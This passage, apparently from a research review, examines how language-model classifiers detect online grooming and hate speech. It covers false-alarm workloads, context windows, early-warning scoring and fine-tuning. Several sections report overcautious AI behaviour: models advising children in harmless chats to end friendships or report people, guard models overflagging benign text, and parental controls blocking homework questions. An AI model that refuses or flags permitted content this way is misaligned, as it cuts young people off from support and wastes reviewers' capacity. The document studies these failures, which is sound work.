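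A false alarm can also cut a young person off from support. Prosser and Edwards point out that online friendships matter most to people who are isolated offline. Yet in the advice half of their experiment, Gemini recommended that one child prioritise face-to-face friendships. Claude 3 Opus warned a child in a purely platonic chat against a romantic relationship, and criticised a boy for pressuring a girl when he had not. It sometimes advised participants in harmless chats to report the other person to the authorities. A teenager who receives such advice about a friend may end the friendship or stop asking for help.

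### Does human review make false alarms acceptable?

Many people who work on moderation would accept a lot of false alarms. A miss can leave a child with an abuser, while a false alarm takes up a minute or two of a moderator's time, as long as the platform doesn't act against the user before the moderator has read the chat. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) makes a related case for using language models as triage assistants and leaving humans to judge cases that depend on context or ambiguous intent. Kaushik and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they counted every doubtful label as unsafe.

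There is evidence that this division of labour can work. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a pilot in a real review queue, where help from a language model improved the use of reviewers' capacity by 41.5 per cent and raised both precision and recall by 9 to 11 percentage points. The work covered hate speech, harassment, extremism and election misinformation. People were already reviewing the queue, and the model was used partly to remove harmless items from it. Private chat usually has no such queue, because nobody reads most conversations, so a grooming classifier creates new work for moderators.

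The argument for tolerating false alarms holds only as long as moderators can read every flag. Once they can't, additional false alarms make them miss grooming conversations that the classifier flagged. On a platform where 100 of 10,000 conversations are grooming, the hypothetical classifier described earlier produces 575 flags, of which 80 are correct. If the moderators have time to read only 200, in no particular order, they will find about 28 of the 100 grooming conversations. A more cautious classifier with 60 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 159 flags. The moderators could read them all and find 60 of the grooming conversations.

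Kaushik and colleagues write that low precision only increased their effort, but they also sampled the flags because checking them all would have taken too much work. They read 440 of the 5,208 conversations the model labelled Absolutely UNSAFE, stopping in each category when they found no new patterns. Sampling is reasonable for a study of what gets past a filter, but a platform that did the same would leave more than 90 per cent of its most serious flags unread.

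The workload on the whole of Roblox would be far larger. Roblox (2025) reports that its systems analyse more than 6 billion chat messages a day, which would make about 120 million blocks of 50 lines. In the study, gpt-oss-120B gave 3.4 per cent of blocks its most severe label with a mention of grooming. At that rate, it would produce about 4 million grooming flags a day. If each flag took one minute to read, reviewing them all would require some 8,500 people working eight hours each without a break. About 1.3 million of the flags would be false alarms if the hand-checked error rate held. These figures are rough because the four games may not be typical of Roblox, but a team of ordinary size could cope only if the true total were at least a hundred times smaller.

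Roblox's own detector, Sentinel, instead adds up weak signals across a user's recent messages and passes only the resulting patterns to a safety team, according to ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety tools. Sentinel produced 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in 2025, as of early August, or roughly one for every billion messages, according to the OECD's *Roblox Deploys AI System Sentinel to Detect and Prevent Child Predatory Behavior* (2025). We can't tell from this figure how many flags the analysts dismissed or how many offenders Sentinel missed, but 1,200 cases are few enough for people to investigate properly.

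American companies also have a legal reason to keep flags few enough for employees to review. If no employee has reviewed the material in an automated report of child abuse, the police need a warrant to open it, and The Decoder reports that getting one can take days or weeks. Too many false alarms could therefore delay the response to real cases, whether the company leaves the flags waiting or forwards them unread.

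Human reviewers make mistakes too. The BBC understands that a moderator double-checked Ryan's case in June and upheld the accusation that Instagram later withdrew. Human review also protects users only if nothing happens to them before it takes place. At Discord, a chat platform, staff are supposed to check every image that the system flags as matching known harmful material, and in the meantime the user only loses the ability to upload files. GMX quotes Discord's explanation that a bug instead banned about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 onwards, and kept them banned even after staff had cleared them. The flagged images included spreadsheets and chessboards, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026).

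## Do the models judge the words or what a message does?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that classifiers miss an offender's small talk and flag a teenager's compliments because they respond more to surface form (the words a message uses) than to function (what the message does to the person who receives it). On this account, harmless text that resembles abuse gets a high score and harmful text in ordinary words gets a low one, so no threshold will fix both errors.

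### The secrecy pair

Sabadin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a contrast pair they made up. An unknown adult writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old, and the child's older sibling sends the same words about a surprise present. Only the adult is isolating the child, but a system that scores just the words will give both messages the same score. The researchers know of no public dataset, in any language, that contains such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

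The pair works better as an illustration than as a test, because even an expert on grooming couldn't tell the two messages apart from the words alone. A classifier that scores them the same may just lack information. But if the prompt includes who is writing to whom and the classifier still scores both messages the same, it is responding to the words.

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to partner abuse, shows how researchers could build many such pairs. It tested each system on 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the relationship. One prompt in each pair named an intimate partner, such as a wife, and the other named someone like "an acquaintance from work". The study used four descriptions of each kind so that the result would not depend on any single word. A grooming study could vary the sender in the same way.

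### Five systems in eleven languages

Without grooming pairs to work with, Sabadin and colleagues turned to hate speech. Their English sentences came from *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of short test cases written to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors, and the other ten languages came from its multilingual successor. They compared two kinds of case:

- Harmless look-alikes (882 to 973 per language) share words with hate speech. Some quote hate in order to condemn it, and others negate it, swear for emphasis or mention a minority group. The English set also has reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group now use among themselves.
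- Implicit hate (138 to 145 cases per language) demeans a group without slurs, profanity or open insults.

The design is deliberately hard on any system that goes by vocabulary, because the suspicious words are mostly in the harmless cases.

The researchers tested a word list, a toxicity classifier fine-tuned in fourteen languages, and three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. To save time, they ran the guard models on a sample of at least 418 look-alikes in most languages.

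The main measure was AUC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful case has the higher score in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well a system separates the two groups regardless of how readily it flags cases.

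The word list and the human annotators give only a yes or a no, so the researchers scored them with balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases not flagged. Balanced accuracy equals AUC when there are only two possible scores.

| System | English | Average of nine languages, including English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
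| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaking annotators | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The word list did worse than guessing in English because it flagged 53 per cent of the harmless look-alikes and only 39 per cent of the implicit hate. Systems did reliably worse than individual annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where annotators labelled 55 per cent of the harmless look-alikes hateful. Annotators' scores in English are unusually high because HateCheck kept only cases on which most annotators agreed.

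Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify largely by form. That fits the word list and the toxicity classifier, but it seems too strong for the larger guard models. The word list's 0.43 is roughly what vocabulary alone achieves on this test, and PolyGuard's 0.87 is much closer to the human score. Scoring below humans also doesn't prove that a model relies on form. A guard model could detect that a sentence condemns the hate it quotes and still flag it because its policy prohibits the quoted words.

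Some of the false alarms result from where the threshold is set. At its usual setting, PolyGuard missed less than 1 per cent of the English implicit hate but flagged 61 per cent of the harmless look-alikes. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9 per cent and flagged 26 per cent, although it was slightly worse at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones. With a higher threshold, PolyGuard would no longer flag many of the harmless cases.

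The simpler systems show the clearest trade-off between false alarms and misses. The word list flagged more look-alikes and missed less hate in languages where it matched more of the vocabulary (a correlation of −0.91 between the two error rates). The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless case ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same threshold of 0.5 led to more misses in French and more false alarms in Portuguese. The guard models showed no such trade-off across languages.

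### Arabic, romanised Hindi and dialect

Larger models improved detection much more in some languages than in others. The average AUC in nine languages rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the large one. It rose by only 0.04 in Arabic and not at all in romanised Hindi, the Latin-letter form that many people type online. PolyGuard did no better in either language, although its developers had trained it on both.

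PolyGuard made more of both errors in Arabic. It flagged 69 per cent of the look-alikes, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16 per cent of the implicit hate, compared with at most 6 per cent in the nine better-served languages. Judged only by false alarms, the three guard models would appear to work best in romanised Hindi, where each flagged fewer look-alikes than in any other language, but they missed between 40 and 77 per cent of the implicit hate there.

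People who know Hindi can easily read the Hindi cases, and the older toxicity classifier separated them better than any guard model did. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) also suggests that the guard models do worse because they lack training examples. It trained simple statistical classifiers on mixed Hindi and English in Latin letters, then tested them on 144 sentences that either used a slur or condemned its use. Even with the slur masked, the best classifier was consistent on 82 per cent of the pairs, because phrases such as "mat bolo" ("don't say") showed which sentences condemned the slur. Contrast pairs are therefore an imperfect test, since a classifier can solve them by picking up other surface cues.

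Sabadin and colleagues didn't test the same sentences in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so they can't separate the effect of the script from that of the language. The implicit hate in each language comes from only about 20 sentence templates, so small differences between languages mean little. But the differences in how much hate the guard models miss are larger than chance would produce.

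Dialect can also bias classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

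Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found a similar weakness in language models. They gave four general-purpose models and four moderation systems 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, and asked whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with annotators from the communities concerned was low (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The moderation systems did not perform consistently better or worse than the general-purpose models, and one of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

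The general-purpose models in that study are old (GPT-4o is the best known). The comparison may also have favoured the annotators, because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the community, while the models' basic prompt only defined the task.

Children's chat is full of slang, abbreviations and mixed languages, so similar gaps could well appear in grooming detection. A classifier might flag a child's ordinary way of talking and miss an offender who copies it. Nobody seems to have measured either error by dialect, and publicly available grooming chats are almost all in English.

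### From hate speech to grooming

Guard models are not zero-shot classifiers, and newer general-purpose models do much better on the English suite. Wang and Song (2026) tested four current ones, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, on all 3,728 HateCheck cases in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, and found balanced accuracies from 0.953 to 0.966. The full suite is easier than the selection that Sabadin and colleagues used, because it includes openly hateful sentences. Still, a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.953 can have flagged at most about 9 per cent of the harmless cases, even if it missed no hateful ones, while the guard models flagged between 26 and 61 per cent of the English look-alikes.

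HateCheck has been public for years, so it may have been in the models' training data. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that current general-purpose models mostly match words, at least when a sentence's purpose is clear from the sentence alone.

Some models still change their verdict when a single word changes. Wang and Song took sentences that HateCheck repeats for seven groups and changed only the name of the group. Hy4 gave different verdicts for different groups in 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates, and MiniMax did so in 0.9 per cent. For example, Hy4 labelled a sentence expressing disdain for "these women" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The difference between the two models suggests that this sensitivity is a fault of particular models rather than the whole approach.

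The difference between grooming and these tests matters more than the choice of model. A HateCheck sentence usually contains everything needed to judge it. For example, a reader can see that a sentence condemns the slur it quotes. But an offender's question about a child's day contains nothing that reveals its purpose, so a model could do very well on HateCheck and still miss grooming. The much smaller models tested by Bihani and colleagues similarly underrated indirect language.

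The guard models were also built for a different task, which is to judge requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy. Sabadin and colleagues gave them isolated statements instead. A grooming chat might fit such a policy even less well. Egal and Taskin list the four categories of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, as dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information. A polite request for secrecy belongs to none of them, so a guard model could let it through even if it interpreted the message correctly.

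Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the argument. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They disclose this, tested no Tuteliq product, and released their code and the result for every case, so others can check the figures. The remedy their title implies needs more caution, because they showed that five existing systems fall short of human annotators but didn't test whether a system designed around behaviour would do any better.

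### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could account for some of the same errors, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Surface form | Messages with the same words get similar scores even when the prompt says who sent them |
| Missing context | The scores separate once the prompt gives the sender, the relationship and the earlier messages |
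| Ambiguous labels | Errors cluster where people or definitions disagree, and more exact instructions remove many of them |
| Safety training | False alarms cluster around sexual or violent words, and are rarer in the same model without safety training |

**Missing context** is the only one of the three explanations that the bare secrecy pair demonstrates, but it can't explain every error. When Claude 3 Opus reported grooming in chats that Prosser and Edwards had said were between adults, it seems to have given the wording more weight than the fact that the participants were adults, as the surface-form explanation predicts. Caution about sexual language would produce the same mistake.

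Ambiguous labels account for some apparent errors. All four of Wang and Song's models gave the "wrong" answer on the same 26 HateCheck cases, when independent mistakes would have produced about three such cases. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups the suite doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck's definition of hate speech excludes such abuse, but the models apparently use a broader one. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, attributes a substantial share of that model's apparent errors to debatable labels.

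Clearer instructions help, as this explanation predicts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that every model flagged fewer random posts from the social network Bluesky when the prompt gave detailed rules instead of only labels. The conflicting rules in the Roblox prompt probably caused errors of this kind.

But a definition doesn't always change a model's answers. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's extra misses on statements about women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Ambiguity also can't explain why the guard models did so much worse than people in English, where the annotators' balanced accuracy was 0.99.

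Safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful output, but it can also make the model too cautious. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) calls this "exaggerated safety" and gives "execute a plan" as an example of a harmless phrase that can trigger it. In *RELIANCE* (2026), an OpenAI moderation model flagged a question about how much a pregnant woman should feel her baby kick as violence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that the controls blocked harmless anatomy homework questions, and that this overblocking was worst when the prompt contained keywords from a restricted category.

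These examples fit the surface-form explanation equally well, since both explanations predict false alarms around suspicious words. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) made this comparison across languages by removing the safety training from openly available models. However, it measured how useful the models were, not how well they detected grooming, and it acknowledges that removing the training may slightly damage other abilities.

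*Safety-Flag* provides the nearest comparison on a flagging task. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 per cent of harmless items and missed 8 per cent of harmful ones. A version further trained to reason before answering flagged 17 per cent and missed 21 per cent. Recall minus the false-alarm rate rose from 0.08 to 0.63, so the retrained version was much better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, as well as less inclined to flag. Later training can evidently change these errors a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. "Flag" was always option A, so some of the original model's false alarms may reflect a preference for the first option.

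Caution doesn't explain misses well, because it wouldn't make a model more likely to let an offender's friendly messages through. Safety training may cause misses in some other way. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) reports that safety training reduced models' ability to detect obvious racial slurs.

Offensive words account for only some of the false alarms. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on harmless online comments, and all eleven raised false alarms more often when a comment contained offensive words. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments without offensive words, but those made up 84 per cent of the harmless comments, so its false-alarm rate was still several times higher when offensive words appeared.

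Topic also seems to matter. When Wang, Yu and colleagues put a topic cue before a comment, the false-alarm rate changed. Mentions of a child's age or an absent parent might affect a grooming classifier in a similar way, causing false alarms on chats that contain nothing sexual or offensive.

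## How much do the errors come from missing context?

No classifier could tell the secrecy pair apart without knowing who sent each message. The share of real errors that comes from missing facts is harder to estimate, because no study seems to have given a model the same grooming chats with and without those facts.

### What an excerpt leaves out

Suppose a classifier receives a short exchange from a game. One player writes that her mum is angry with her again. The other replies "that's so unfair, you can always talk to me" and suggests switching to another app because the game's chat is slow. Friends say such things all the time, but each further fact can change how the exchange reads:

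- Ages: if both players are 13, this is ordinary sympathy. If one is 13 and the other 36, it needs an explanation.
- Relationship: the 36-year-old may be her uncle, which would make the exchange look ordinary again (although relatives also abuse children). He may also be a man she met in the game nine days ago.
- Earlier conversations: last week he asked whether her mother ever checks her phone. His sympathy now looks like an attempt to come between them.
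- Other children: his account has sent nearly the same message to 14 other children this month.
- The other app: once there, he may talk only about the game, or he may ask her to keep the friendship secret.

Facts like these can be much stronger evidence than the wording of a chat. In the earlier example, a compliment was three times as common in grooming chats as in harmless ones, and it raised the probability of grooming from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. If the pattern of contacting other children were 200 times as common in grooming cases, an invented figure, it would raise the same 0.1 per cent to about 17 per cent. A platform has a record of whom its users contact, but a classifier that receives a single chat can't see it.

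Researchers have tried harder to recover users' ages than any other missing context. Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis* that the critical step is to establish whether an adult is talking to a child. Profiles are a poor guide because both offenders and children lie about their ages. Thorn's *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 and reports that almost half had used a platform before reaching its minimum age, most often by giving a false age or birth date.

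Street and colleagues instead infer age from language. A fine-tuned classifier labels each message as adult or child, and a statistical test checks whether one label is more common among a speaker's messages than chance would explain. If one speaker is classified as an adult and the other as a child, the method labels the chat as grooming. They acknowledge that this would also flag other conversations between adults and children, such as those with a relative, and that some offenders write as if they were children.

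The "children" in these chats were adult decoys, so the classifier may have learned how adults imitate children, which isn't necessarily how children write. *Developing an extended online grooming dataset* tested the method on 137 newer decoy transcripts from Discord and found that F1 for whole transcripts was 0.11 to 0.18 lower than on the original data.

A model may not use the facts it is given. Prosser and Edwards told six models which speaker was the adult and which was the child, and the models still misjudged some of the milder grooming excerpts, so missing ages can't explain those errors.

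People also struggle when they have only part of a conversation. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* used Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. Annotators saw the ten messages before each one they labelled, because many messages made no sense in isolation. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2 per cent of the time, but mostly because harassment was so rare. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.11, which implies that they agreed on roughly one in 15 of the messages that either flagged. Ten messages may have been too few, or the annotators may have had different ideas of what counts as harassment. The study can't show which, and it covered harassment rather than grooming.

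### Short and long windows

A window is the run of consecutive messages that a classifier receives at once. The complete grooming chats that Vogt and colleagues collected average 2,075 messages, so a window of 50 covers about 2.4 per cent of a chat of average length. If an offender asks about a girl's parents on Monday, comforts her after an argument on Thursday and suggests another app on Sunday, each exchange may fall in a separate short window and look harmless there. Users also spread meaning over several messages, and a window can begin or end between them.

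The Roblox recordings provide even less context. They average 19 messages per user, and Kaushik and Hasan reconnected to the game servers every hour. A friendship that developed over several days would appear in them only as scattered fragments, if at all, and blocks larger than the 50 lines they used would not have restored the missing conversation.

Even a little more context can help. Cook and colleagues trained a classifier that found far more of the rapport-building when it also received the four preceding messages. But so few messages would rarely show whether a stranger's friendliness is sincere.

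Current language models can process a whole grooming chat, which averages about 9,300 words in the collection that Vogt and colleagues used. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. If a classifier checks a chat of 2,075 messages after every new message, using a sliding window of 50, it processes about 103,000 messages in total, counting repeats. If it starts from the beginning each time, it processes about 2.15 million, or 21 times as many. Storing intermediate results would save some of this work, and checking less often would save more but delay any warning. Kaushik and Hasan warn that following continuous conversations could be unsustainable for a platform with millions of users.

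A long window can also cause a model to miss grooming. A single question about who is at home may be all that distinguishes a grooming chat from a friendly one, and a model can easily overlook it in the middle of a long text. Long windows may also cause false alarms, because two friends who talk for months will eventually produce most of the signs that grooming and friendship share, and a classifier that receives the whole chat at once may take them together as evidence of grooming. None of the studies here measured how either error changes with window length when a general-purpose model judges grooming chats.

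Newsday reports that Roblox's detector, Sentinel, takes one-minute snapshots of chat, although the company's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, says that grooming behaviour appears "over a very long period of time". According to ROOST, Sentinel compares messages with an index of harmless communication and an index of messages that Roblox removed for endangering children, then adds up the weak signals for each user over time. The total can reveal a pattern that no single snapshot contains, but it doesn't show the user's relationship with any particular child or what happens outside Roblox.

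### Who is talking to whom

In a group chat, unlike a private chat between two people, the classifier has to work out who each message is meant for. Suppose one player asks "how old are you?", a second writes "nine" and a third writes "add me". The second player may have given her age to a stranger who now wants to contact her. Or she may have been telling someone else how many pets she has, while the third player was talking to a friend.

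Public game chat makes it especially difficult to tell who a message is for, because a 50-line block can mix several conversations. If everyone on a full server talked equally, the block would contain about three lines from each Brookhaven player and one from each Adopt Me! player. A wrong guess about the recipient can cause a false alarm by linking a harmless question to a child's answer, or a missed case by separating an offender's question from the child it was meant for.

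Commonly used grooming datasets don't test this skill. Vogt and colleagues kept only segments between exactly two people, and argue that grooming is very rare in group chats because offenders depend on going unnoticed. That seems right for most of a grooming relationship, but less so for its beginning. Kaushik and Hasan found apparent approaches in public chat, including requests for ages and for accounts on other apps. Public chat may therefore contain the first few minutes of a relationship but little of what follows.

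### Warning early

A classifier that recognises grooming only once the chat is complete may help the police, but the abuse may already have happened. Vogt and colleagues therefore defined a task called early sexual predator detection, in which the detector receives a chat one message at a time and decides after each whether to raise a warning. A warning ends the test for that chat. The detector never declares an unfinished chat safe, because a chat that opens harmlessly may still turn into grooming.

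Their score depends on both accuracy and speed. If the warning comes at message l, the detector incurs a penalty between 0 and 1:

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

A warning at the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 for later warnings. The number p controls how fast the penalty rises. Vogt and colleagues set it at about 0.0123, which gives a penalty of 0.5 at message 90. They chose that point because half of the chats with labelled messages had reached 20 grooming messages by then. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats that the detector caught, and the final score is F1 multiplied by speed.

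A detector that catches three grooming chats and warns at messages 11, 51 and 181 gets penalties of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.80. The median penalty is 0.30, so the speed is 0.70. If the detector's F1 is 0.80, its final score is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56.

The example also shows a weakness of using the median. If the slowest warning had come at message 1,000, the median and the score would have stayed the same, although the third child would have gone unprotected for far longer. Another weakness is that the same value of p is used for every chat, even though Vogt and colleagues found no typical point at which a chat becomes suspicious. The point they used had a standard deviation of about 200 messages, and they suggest setting p separately for each chat in future.

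Of the three fine-tuned detectors, BERT-base warned earliest, after a median of 18 messages. MobileBERT, which is small enough to run on a phone, took 44, and BERT-large took 54. Requiring more windows to be flagged as suspicious before a warning improved precision but caused delays and more misses.

Moving windows also created a mismatch with the training data, because the detectors were trained on segments that often began with a greeting, whereas most windows start mid-conversation. A zero-shot classifier hasn't been trained on such segments, but it may also misclassify an excerpt that starts with "ok but don't be mad".

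A fast warning isn't necessarily a well-founded one. As described earlier, An and colleagues found that BERT-base often raised its alarm at a message that fitted none of the grooming categories. They trained a new detector, SCoRL, with a reward for quick alarms at risky messages (those that introduce sexual topics or work towards a meeting) and a penalty for alarms elsewhere. The published precision and recall figures imply these counts for the 69 grooming chats and the harmless segments in their test:

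| Where the alarm came | BERT-base | SCoRL |
|---|---|---|
| At a risky message in a grooming chat | 15 | 59 |
| At another message in a grooming chat | 54 | 9 |
| In a harmless segment | 252 | 56 |

If only alarms at risky messages count as correct, SCoRL's precision is 0.48, compared with 0.05 for BERT-base. But SCoRL's speed is lower (0.57, compared with 0.69), so much of the improvement comes with waiting for clearer evidence. A child is therefore exposed for longer before anyone intervenes. On average, both detectors raised their alarms within the first fifth of the conversation, which is about 400 messages for an average chat in this test.

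*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) explores federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's messages in one place. This could make it easier to learn from private chats, but the detector would still have to judge unfinished conversations. All these early-detection systems are fine-tuned classifiers, so we can't infer from their speeds how soon a zero-shot classifier would warn.

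### Turn-by-turn judgements of housing scams

The closest test of general-purpose models on manipulation that develops over a conversation concerns fraud. For *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 synthetic conversations in which someone wants to rent a home. Sixty are legitimate, and in the other 240 the contact lacks the authority they claim, has no control over the property, makes a claim without enough evidence, or sends the renter to an unauthorised site. Each version comes in three styles, from openly pushy to professional, so that the wording alone doesn't reveal which conversations are fraudulent.

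Five models judged each conversation live. After each message from the contact, the model received the conversation so far, its own earlier answers and some public records. It then had to choose "continue", "verify", "warn" or "stop", and any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention. In a separate test, the same models received each finished transcript and gave a single judgement.

The next table shows how many conversations led to an intervention. The transcript figures are calculated from the differences Xu and colleagues report between the two tests.

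| Model | Scams, live (of 240) | Scams, transcript (of 240) | Legitimate, live (of 60) | Legitimate, transcript (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 67 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 | 174 | 1 | 0 |

Qwen never intervened, while Claude intervened in 96 per cent of the scams, always before the contact asked the renter to upload documents and pay a fee. No model explicitly endorsed the unsafe request, so a test that measured only bad advice would have rated Qwen and Claude equally safe.

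Every model that intervened at all did so more often live than when it read the finished transcript, even though the transcript contains all the evidence. In a live test, a model has up to five chances to intervene and only needs to intervene once. It is also asked for advice while the renter can still use it. Xu and colleagues caution that the two tests differ in several ways, so the result doesn't mean that more context makes models worse.

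Missing information wasn't the only problem, though. With the full transcript, GPT-4o correctly identified insufficient evidence as the fault in 38 of 60 such cases, yet it chose "continue" in all 60, so it never gave a warning. Claude sometimes did the reverse, naming the wrong fault in 36 of its 231 live interventions.

Repeated judgements also create more chances for a false alarm. Llama and GPT-4o raised no false alarms on finished transcripts, but intervened in 19 and 12 of the 60 legitimate conversations when judging live. The effect could be much larger in a long friendship. If each check had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 2,000 checks would be 86 per cent. The real figure would be lower because successive windows overlap, but a false-alarm rate measured on short excerpts could still greatly understate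 the risk over a long friendship.

Good results on housing didn't carry over to job offers. In a smaller test with 80 fraudulent and 20 genuine offers, Claude intervened in 96 per cent of the scams but also in 17 of the 20 genuine cases. Its recall minus its false-alarm rate fell from 0.95 on housing to 0.11 on jobs. Qwen went from never intervening to intervening in 90 per cent of the scams and 16 of the 20 genuine cases. GPT-4.1-mini raised no false alarms but caught only 56 per cent of the scams. Twenty genuine cases are too few for precise rates, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

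The study gives good reason to test grooming classifiers on unfolding chats as well as finished ones, but its scores can't be used as estimates for grooming. A model's false-alarm rate can rise from 2 per cent for housing to 85 per cent for jobs, so we can't use either figure to predict the rate for children's friendships.

The housing task also supplied the kind of context that grooming chats lack. Models could check a contact's claims against staff directories and property records, but no public record shows why an adult is being kind to a child. The evidence of fraud appeared before a single, well-defined request. In grooming, the trust-building may continue for weeks, and the harm may start without any request to meet. The fraudulent contacts also followed a fixed script, whereas an offender adapts to the child's replies. Advising a renter to verify a claim has minor consequences, but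 an alarm about grooming can lead to a police investigation, so a platform would want more evidence before acting. Waiting for that evidence would delay the warning.

### When the conversation moves to another app

A request to move to another platform combines most of these difficulties. It may be only a few words long, and children make the same request when they want to share videos or play a different game. Its purpose becomes clear from what happens next, which the first platform can't observe. The NSPCC notes that offenders can move children to end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read the messages.

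A grooming chat may stop on the first platform after an exchange of usernames, but many chats between children who have become friends stop there too. Researchers who have only the first platform's chats can't tell which requests to move to another app led to abuse, so they can't measure how many dangerous ones a classifier missed. Labelling every such request as unsafe, as Kaushik and Hasan did, doesn't solve this. A proper test would need chats from both apps, linked by user, with a reliable record of what happened.

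The second platform has only the later half of the conversation. Its copy may begin with two people who already know each other, without the first approach or the questions about age and parents. A request for a photo early in that half could look like part of an established friendship. Thorn describes a related problem for safety teams, in which sexualised contact develops along a pathway but appears as "one single isolated violation".

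Moving a chat to another app also leaves a detector less time to give a warning. In the test by Vogt and colleagues, MobileBERT typically needed 44 messages and BERT-large needed 54. If an offender persuades a child to switch apps after 30 messages, a detector that slow will often run out of messages before it can warn anyone. This problem doesn't show up in tests on decoy chats, because those chats continue for hundreds or thousands of messages in a single log.

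## What reduces these errors?

Fine-tuning has the largest measured effect of all the remedies, but most of the measurements come from film dialogue and invented chats about abuse. Changing the prompt helps less reliably. Companies that combine several remedies in working systems have published almost nothing about their error rates.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reduce both misses and false alarms, because the model learns from examples how to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. However, someone has to collect and label those examples.

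The most recent comparison, from August 2026, uses Lyu and colleagues' synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls. Each message has one of eight labels, six for what the abuser is doing (surveillance, demand, accusation, manipulation, ultimatum or threat) plus "non-toxic" and "other". The researchers fine-tuned three encoders (small models that classify text rather than write it) and gave the same task to three general-purpose models with zero-shot prompts. They scored each model with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the eight categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

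| Model | Method | Message alone | With the earlier dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Fine-tuned | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5.2 | Zero-shot | 0.484 | 0.667 |
| Gemini | Zero-shot | 0.514 | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek | Zero-shot | 0.516 | 0.459 |

Context made almost no difference to the fine-tuned models, while GPT-5.2 gained 0.183 and DeepSeek lost 0.057. The zero-shot changes may be mostly noise. All six zero-shot accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests a test of only about 100 messages. If so, GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy from 70 to 74 per cent means it classified only about four more messages correctly.

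The fine-tuned models also had an advantage that they wouldn't have on real chat. A program wrote the messages using the labels as a guide, so a classifier could learn its wording for a "demand". Lyu and colleagues present the test as a check that the labels can be recovered from the text, not as evidence about real abuse. On the separate task of identifying the relationship between abuser and victim, zero-shot Gemini (0.665) beat the best fine-tuned model (0.629).

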